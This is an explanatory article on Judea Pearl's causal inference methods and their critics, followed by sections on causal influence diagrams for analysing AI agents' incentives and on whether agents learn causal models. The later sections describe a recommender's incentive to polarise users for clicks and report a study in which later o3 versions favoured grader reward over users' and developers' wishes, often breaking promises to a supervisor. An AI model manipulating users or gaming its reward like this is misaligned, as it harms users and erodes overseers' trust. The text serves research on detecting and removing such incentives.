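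1. **Update** beliefs about the unobserved factors, using what happened. The sprinkler was on, so P(dry | on) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The wet grass adds nothing, since the sprinkler was enough to wet it. The probability that it rained is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.
2. **Change** the model by replacing the sprinkler's equation with "off". The updated beliefs about the season and the rain remain, because the sprinkler affects neither.
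3. **Predict** the result in the changed model. The grass is wet only if it rained, so the answer is 0.20.

This is lower than 0.35 because the running sprinkler pointed to the dry season, and imagining it off does not cancel that evidence.

Other counterfactuals need more than a causal graph and its tables. Pearl imagines a large randomised trial in which half the treated patients die and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may be one that would kill half the patients and save the other half. Both possibilities give the same probabilities for every observation and every intervention, but they have different implications for Joe, who took the treatment and died. In the first case he would have died anyway, and in the second he would have lived without it. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of the equations. The sprinkler's tables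 were enough only because rain and the sprinkler together determine whether the grass is wet.

### Effects from records alone

The gardener had a table for every variable, but researchers often lack tables for some of theirs. Pearl's 1995 paper opens with a study of whether fumigating soil raises the yield of oats by controlling eelworms. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choices depend on how many eelworms were there last year, which nobody counted. Comparing fumigated plots with the rest would therefore mix the effect of fumigation with the effect of the worms. Statisticians call this confounding, and a larger sample does not remove it.

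Pearl's back-door criterion is a test of whether a set of measured variables, Z, is enough to remove the confounding between X and Y. It has two conditions:

- No variable in Z is downstream of X.
- Z blocks, in the sense of d-separation, every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

Such "back-door" paths carry association that X does not cause. If Z meets both conditions, the effect follows from the adjustment formula:

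P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z).

Ordinary conditioning uses the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). In the garden, the back-door path is sprinkler ← season → rain → wet. Conditioning on the sprinkler being off gives the dry and rainy seasons weights of 0.2 and 0.8, while adjusting for the season gives them 0.5 each, so conditioning yields 0.50 and adjustment yields 0.35. Rain also blocks the path, so a gardener with no record of the season could adjust for rain instead. The probability of rain is 0.35, so the sum is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0, which is again 0.35.

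Sometimes no measured variable blocks the back door. Suppose that an unmeasured gene gives people both a craving for nicotine and a tendency to lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, then measurements of tar solve the problem. With x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer,

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(z | x) × [sum over x′ of P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)].

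The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar, which the gene does not confound. The bracket is the effect of tar on cancer, adjusted for smoking. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, commenting on the paper, thought that researchers could rarely make such assumptions with any confidence.

Pearl derived both formulas from three rules, which he called the do-calculus. With them one tries to turn an expression containing do into one that contains only ordinary probabilities. Each rule has a d-separation test, which one applies after deleting the arrows into any variable already set by intervention:

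- **Rule 1** permits adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Z and Y are independent given X and W in that graph. With the sprinkler switched off, the season tells the gardener nothing more about the grass once she knows whether it rained.
- **Rule 2** permits exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if Z and Y are independent given X and W after one also deletes the arrows out of Z. Only back-door paths from Z then remain. For example, P(wet | do(off), season) = P(wet | off, season).
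- **Rule 3** permits adding or dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Z and Y are independent given X and W after one also deletes the arrows into those variables in Z that are not upstream of W. For example, P(season | do(off)) = P(season), because the sprinkler does not affect the season.

The adjustment formula for the garden can be derived in three steps. By the laws of probability, P(wet | do(off)) equals the sum, over the two seasons, of P(wet | do(off), season) × P(season | do(off)). Rule 2 then replaces do(off) with off in the first factor, and rule 3 deletes do(off) from the second. In the fumigation study, a longer derivation shows that the treatment's effect on yields can be estimated from measurements of treatment, yields, and the eelworm population before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season.

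In 1995 Pearl did not know whether his rules could find every effect that the graph and the data determine. Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* and Huang and Valtorta's *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* proved in 2006 that they can. If no sequence of steps removes every do, some models fit the same graph and data but imply different effects, and no method can choose between them without further assumptions. This happens, for instance, when an unmeasured variable affects both X and Y and the researcher has measured only X and Y. Finding the right sequence can be hard, but Shpitser and Pearl also supplied an algorithm that produces a formula for the effect whenever one exists.

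In the same year, Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* extended the proof to effects among people with particular observed characteristics. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash's *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) extended it to cases where researchers also have data from certain experiments. But a completeness proof covers only a particular problem, and *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) identifies a different one for which the rules are not enough. Pearl's analysis also assumes a sample so large that chance plays no part, so estimating an effect from a real sample still requires ordinary statistics.

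### Where the graph comes from

Pearl's methods depend on having the right graph. He called this their basic limitation, since observational studies usually cannot test a graph's causal assumptions. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum gave the example of a trial of clofibrate, a drug for lowering blood fats. Among patients given the drug, 15 per cent of those who took it as instructed died within five years, against 25 per cent of those who did not. Among patients given the placebo, the figures were 15 and 28 per cent, and total mortality in the two groups was similar. Someone who looked only at the drug group and assumed a simple chain from assignment to consumption to survival would wrongly conclude that the drug saved lives.

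Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong graph. The correct one includes unmeasured causes of both taking the pills and surviving, and the rules yield no estimate from it. Pearl added that the chain Rosenbaum drew implied an independence that the trial's own data contradicted. This reply answers the objection to the mathematics, but it is less help to a researcher who has drawn the wrong graph and has no placebo group to expose the mistake. David Freedman, another statistician, thought that Pearl had stated the assumptions behind causal inference sharply, but that validating them remained an unsolved problem.

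Data can determine the direction of only some arrows in a causal graph. The common effect in rain → wet ← sprinkler produces different independences from a chain, so a researcher can tell the two apart from data. A chain, the same chain reversed and a common cause all produce the same independences, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Even telling a common effect from a chain requires an assumption that Spirtes and his colleagues call faithfulness, which is that the independences in the data come from the graph and not from a coincidence of the numbers. To orient the remaining arrows, a researcher needs experiments, knowledge of which event came first, or expert judgement. Pearl accepts this, writing in *Causality* that "behind every causal claim there must lie some causal assumption".

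### Changing one mechanism at a time

Deleting a single equation from a causal model assumes that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that real mechanisms can be changed separately. For example, a model of a market might have one equation for how producers set prices and another for how consumers respond. A government price control replaces the first equation, but consumers who expect shortages may start hoarding, which changes the second equation too.

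Freedman and Glenn Shafer raised similar worries in 1995. Shafer noted that anyone who tried to fix the number of birds eating the eelworms would fall short of the target and might affect the crop in other ways. Pearl answered that do(X = x) describes a hypothetical intervention, which leaves the other mechanisms alone by definition. If every practical way of fixing X has side effects, he said, the modeller should represent the action as several interventions at once. To account for hoarding, he would add equations for consumers' expectations.

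He also argued that everyday counterfactuals depend on the same idealisation. Someone who says a patient would have survived with the treatment is not considering the possibility that the patient takes it and then shoots himself. This is a good defence of the definition, but a government planning a price control still has to find out what else the policy will change, and the do-operator does not help with that.

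### Testing a counterfactual

Philip Dawid objected to counterfactuals, though not to causal graphs. As editor of the journal *Biometrika*, he had published Pearl's 1995 paper, by Pearl's account against the advice of negative reviewers. In the discussion printed with it, Dawid distinguished questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. A court faces the second kind of question when it has to decide whether a man's exposure to radiation at work caused his child's leukaemia, but nobody can observe the same child without the exposure. By 2000 Dawid was arguing that the answers to such questions may depend on assumptions that no one can test. In Joe's case, one model puts the chance that he would have survived untreated at zero and another puts it at one, though both fit the trial perfectly.

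Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that scientific laws also imply counterfactuals. Ohm's law can be used to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. Likewise, if aspirin cured someone's headache, it should be more likely than average to help that person next time, and repeated trials can check this. The check works only if the person's response to aspirin stays the same, which Pearl considered testable in principle.

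Joe cannot take part in a second trial, so *Causality* offers an indirect test. Among treated patients who died in the first trial, the share who would have lived without treatment equals the share of untreated survivors who would die if treated later. An experimenter could in principle measure the second share, again assuming that people's responses persist. Pearl's reply therefore works for repeatable events and for some claims about groups. Dawid's warning still largely applies to a case like the child's leukaemia, where the question is about one person and no one could ethically run the experiment.

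### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians and economists prefer to work without graphs. They use the potential-outcomes framework, which Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s from Jerzy Neyman's 1923 notation for experiments. Y1 and Y0 stand for the outcomes the same person would have with and without treatment, and a researcher sees only one of the two. Researchers state their causal assumptions as independences, for example that among people of the same age, Y1 and Y0 are independent of who takes the treatment.

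Guido Imbens and Rubin argued in 1995 that graphs leave out some useful knowledge. In a trial where patients may ignore their instructions, researchers often assume that nobody would do the opposite of whatever they were told. No arrow in an ordinary causal graph represents this assumption, which, with some others, lets researchers estimate the treatment's average effect on those who comply. Imbens and Rubin also feared that graphs would "lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence". In the smoking example, smokers might be more likely to live in cities and breathe tar from polluted air, which would invalidate the formula. Pearl replied that the graph plainly shows the assumption that rules this out, because it has no link for unmeasured common causes of smoking and tar.

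The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proved in 1998 that the two frameworks are logically equivalent, and Pearl compares the choice between them to choosing polar or Cartesian coordinates for a geometry problem. Researchers still disagree about which assumptions people can state and judge more reliably. Pearl thinks hardly anyone can judge independences among unobserved outcomes unaided, whereas researchers already think in terms of what causes what. Spirtes and his colleagues reported similar difficulties among experts they had met, though their report rests on experience and not on a controlled comparison. Imbens and Rubin were right that graphs alone cannot express every useful assumption. Structural equations can express the assumption about compliance, and Pearl recommends adding assumptions of this kind when the do-calculus gives no answer.

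## How are causal graphs used to study the incentives of AI agents?

In Pearl's models an intervention comes from outside the graph, and the graph does not represent anyone's reasons for making it. Ronald Howard and James Matheson's influence diagram, which dates from the early 1980s, includes the decision-maker by adding nodes for their decisions and for what they value. Decision analysts used it to help people decide better. Between 2019 and 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, combined influence diagrams with Pearl's causal models to predict what an AI system would try to do, given its objective.

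### Putting an agent into the graph

The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not all be causal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, required that they should be, and called the result a causal influence diagram. It has three kinds of node:

- A chance node is a variable in the environment, with a table of probabilities as in a Bayesian network.
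- A decision node is something the agent chooses. It has no table, because the agent supplies the rule for choosing, called its policy.
- A utility node is a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average.

An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what information the agent has when it chooses. In the paper's example, an app recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness, which is the utility node. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the app cannot measure, so the only information link comes from the step count on a fitness tracker. Once the agent has a policy, the decision node behaves like any other variable and the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model.

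In the 2019 paper, an agent has an incentive to intervene on a variable whenever it would gain from setting that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this definition overstates what drives behaviour. For example, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. Carey and colleagues therefore asked what an agent can achieve through its own decision, which is a counterfactual question, so they replaced the probability tables with structural equations.

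### Four concepts and a test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out four concepts for a single decision:

- A variable has *value of information* if the agent could obtain more utility by observing it before deciding.
- There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy would change its decision after some change to that variable.
- A variable has *value of control* if the agent could obtain more utility by setting it directly.
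- There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing it through the decision is a way for the agent to raise its utility.

The paper's example of a university that predicts applicants' grades shows why value of information and response incentives need to be separate concepts. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the student's later grades. The program is given the student's school but not their race. Race has no value of information, because it would not improve the prediction once the school is known. But race does have a response incentive, since a student of another race might have attended another school and received a different prediction. If the university withholds the school from the program, the response incentive disappears, and race gains value of information because it helps predict which school the student attended.

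For an instrumental control incentive the test is short. A graph permits one on a variable X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U:

D → ... → X → ... → U.

The test is sound, meaning that if no path leads from the decision D through X to the utility U, no set of equations for the graph can give the agent the incentive. This is because the decision cannot change X without a path from D to X, and changing X cannot change the utility without a path from X to U. The test is also complete, meaning that if such a path exists, at least one set of equations for the graph produces the incentive, so a more precise test would need information beyond the graph.

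### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The user's original opinions influence a model of those opinions, and an information link runs from the model to the choice of posts. The posts influence both the clicks and the user's later opinions, and the later opinions also influence the clicks. The graph therefore contains the path

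posts → later opinions → clicks,

so the system may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The original opinions have value of control, since the system would gain if it could choose them, but no path leads to them from the decision.

Some invented numbers show what the definition requires. Suppose that political posts polarise a moderate user, that neutral posts leave him moderate, and that he clicks with these probabilities:

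| Posts | If he is moderate | If he is polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The optimal policy is to show political posts, for a click rate of 0.6. Now keep the posts political, but give the user the opinions he would have had after neutral posts. The rate falls to 0.2. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

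E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where E is the expected value given what the agent observes. Here 0.2 differs from 0.6, and the whole difference comes from the user's changed opinions.

The designers can remove the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts still influence the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks, so the path that created the incentive is gone. With the numbers above, the predicted rates are 0.2 for political posts and 0.3 for neutral ones, so the system shows neutral posts. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, which leads it to look for posts the user will like.

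The remedy works only if the prediction concerns the original user. If engineers train the predictor on people whom earlier posts have already polarised, its predictions will include the effect the designers wanted to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would receive if the system showed it on its own. Even then, the system may change opinions by accident, because a user who already likes political posts will keep receiving them and may become more extreme.

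### What the path does not settle

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If a polarised user in the table clicked on political posts with probability 0.25 instead of 0.6, the arrows would be the same, but the best policy would be to show neutral posts. The user clicks on those equally often whatever his opinions, so the incentive would disappear. The graph also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

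The test also depends on a correctly drawn graph, as all of Pearl's methods do. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because many of the arrows follow from how the designers build the agent and its objective. This holds for the arrow from clicks to reward, but less so for the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about psychology.

Finally, the definitions concern optimal policies, but a trained system may never discover a manipulation that would increase its reward, or may have learned to pursue something other than reward. Researchers have to test its behaviour to find out. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They found that later versions more often chose what they believed their grader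 rewarded over what users or developers wanted. According to the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke a promise to its supervisor 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent.

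### Several decisions and several agents

The 2021 theorem covers a single decision, although the choice of a whole policy can be treated as one decision. *MONA* (2025) applies the test step by step to an agent that acts many times. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, each action affects the next state and, through it, later states and rewards, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on all of them. The alternative training method in *MONA* judges each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of it. This cuts the causal path through later states, so the agent no longer has the incentive on anything after the current step. An agent trained this way has no reason to prepare a trick that would increase its reward several steps later, but it can plan ahead usefully only as far as the overseer recognises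 good plans.

In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), these diagrams compactly represent games that would be intractable as a tree of every possible sequence of moves. Later researchers added structural equations to create "structural causal games", which can also be used to study interventions. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary influence diagram models the decisions of only one agent, whereas the multi-agent version also treats an adversary's choice as strategic, so an opponent can respond.

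Recent work has put the diagrams to other uses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that builds a diagram from a causal graph by adding a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws a diagram of its task, consults it before acting and revises it as new information comes in. People can inspect the diagram, but its arrows may be wrong if the model is wrong about cause and effect.

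### Do AI systems learn causal models?

Pearl long thought that machines could not learn cause and effect from observation alone. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie described a "ladder of causation" with observation on the first rung, intervention on the second and counterfactuals on the third. They placed machine learning on the first rung because it fitted functions to observational data, which cannot settle questions on the higher rungs. For example, data showing that fire and smoke occur together do not establish which causes the other. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said he expected that causal reasoning could give machines human-level intelligence.

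Pearl revised part of this in response to language models. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview by Mackenzie (2023), he said he had overlooked the possibility that the training text would contain causal information. He had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner shot by two riflemen on a captain's signal, and whether the man would have lived if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the other rifleman would still have killed him. Pearl's mathematical point still holds, because a book that reports what happens when people put out fires contains more than observations of fires and smoke.

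Pearl said that ChatGPT would need prompting from scratch on another problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations, and he did not conclude that it had a causal model. This informal test of a 2023 system is weak evidence about 2026 models. Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", since a chess program learns from its own interventions but, without a causal model, cannot infer the effect of a move it has never tried. He was still sceptical in January 2026, when he and Sam Harris discussed why language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence in Harris's podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026).

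Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, started from what an agent can do instead of how it learns. They proved that an agent which copes well enough with changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, whatever its design or training. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which its utility depends. Predicting an outcome qualifies, but steering a robot does not.
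- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent has low regret, meaning that it falls little short of the best possible expected utility, after any change from a large set. The set includes fixing or shifting any variable in the environment, and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. An agent that copes without knowing must have learned at least as much.

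If an agent has zero regret, an observer can recover the exact causal graph and probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility, except in rare, finely tuned environments. If the agent has a little regret, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. In the earlier garden example, suppose an agent chooses between boots and shoes, and scores a point for boots on wet grass or shoes on dry. An experimenter switches the sprinkler off and, with probability q, also soaks the grass. The probability of wet grass is then q + (1 − q) × 0.35, so a good agent changes from shoes to boots when q passes 0.23. An observer who sees where the choice changes can calculate 0.35, the probability of wet grass when the sprinkler is switched off. An agent that confused seeing the sprinkler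 off with switching it off would use 0.50 instead and choose boots for any q above zero.

This theorem is compatible with Pearl's claim. It does not explain where the causal knowledge comes from, and Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. An agent trained only on observations would therefore fail after some of the changes, unless it had further assumptions or, like a language model, learned from text about causes. The theorem also applies only to agents that succeed after a very wide range of changes, so good performance on familiar tasks does not show that a system has a full causal model.

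Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped the restriction that decisions leave the environment alone, and considered new goals instead of new environments. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, which the agent observes fully and whose rules never change. The agent must handle every goal made of up to n successive subgoals, where n is at least 2, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

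√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. The observer estimates the probability by giving the agent a choice between two goals and noting which it pursues, since a competent agent picks the one that is more likely to be achieved. This does not work for all agents that care only about the immediate result of an action, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act optimally even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities.

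They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

The model in this second theorem contains less causal information than the one in the first. It predicts the effects of an action, but if two variables change in the same time step, it usually cannot show which influenced the other. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Both theorems concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan.

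Such extraction could supply the causal graphs that incentive analysis has to assume. Richens and Everitt suggest it as an answer to critics who say causal definitions of harm or manipulation are impractical because nobody has the causal models those definitions require. So far they have recovered models only from small simulated problems. For a recommender with real users, an observer would have to record its choices under many changes to those users' opinions, or simulate those changes faithfully.
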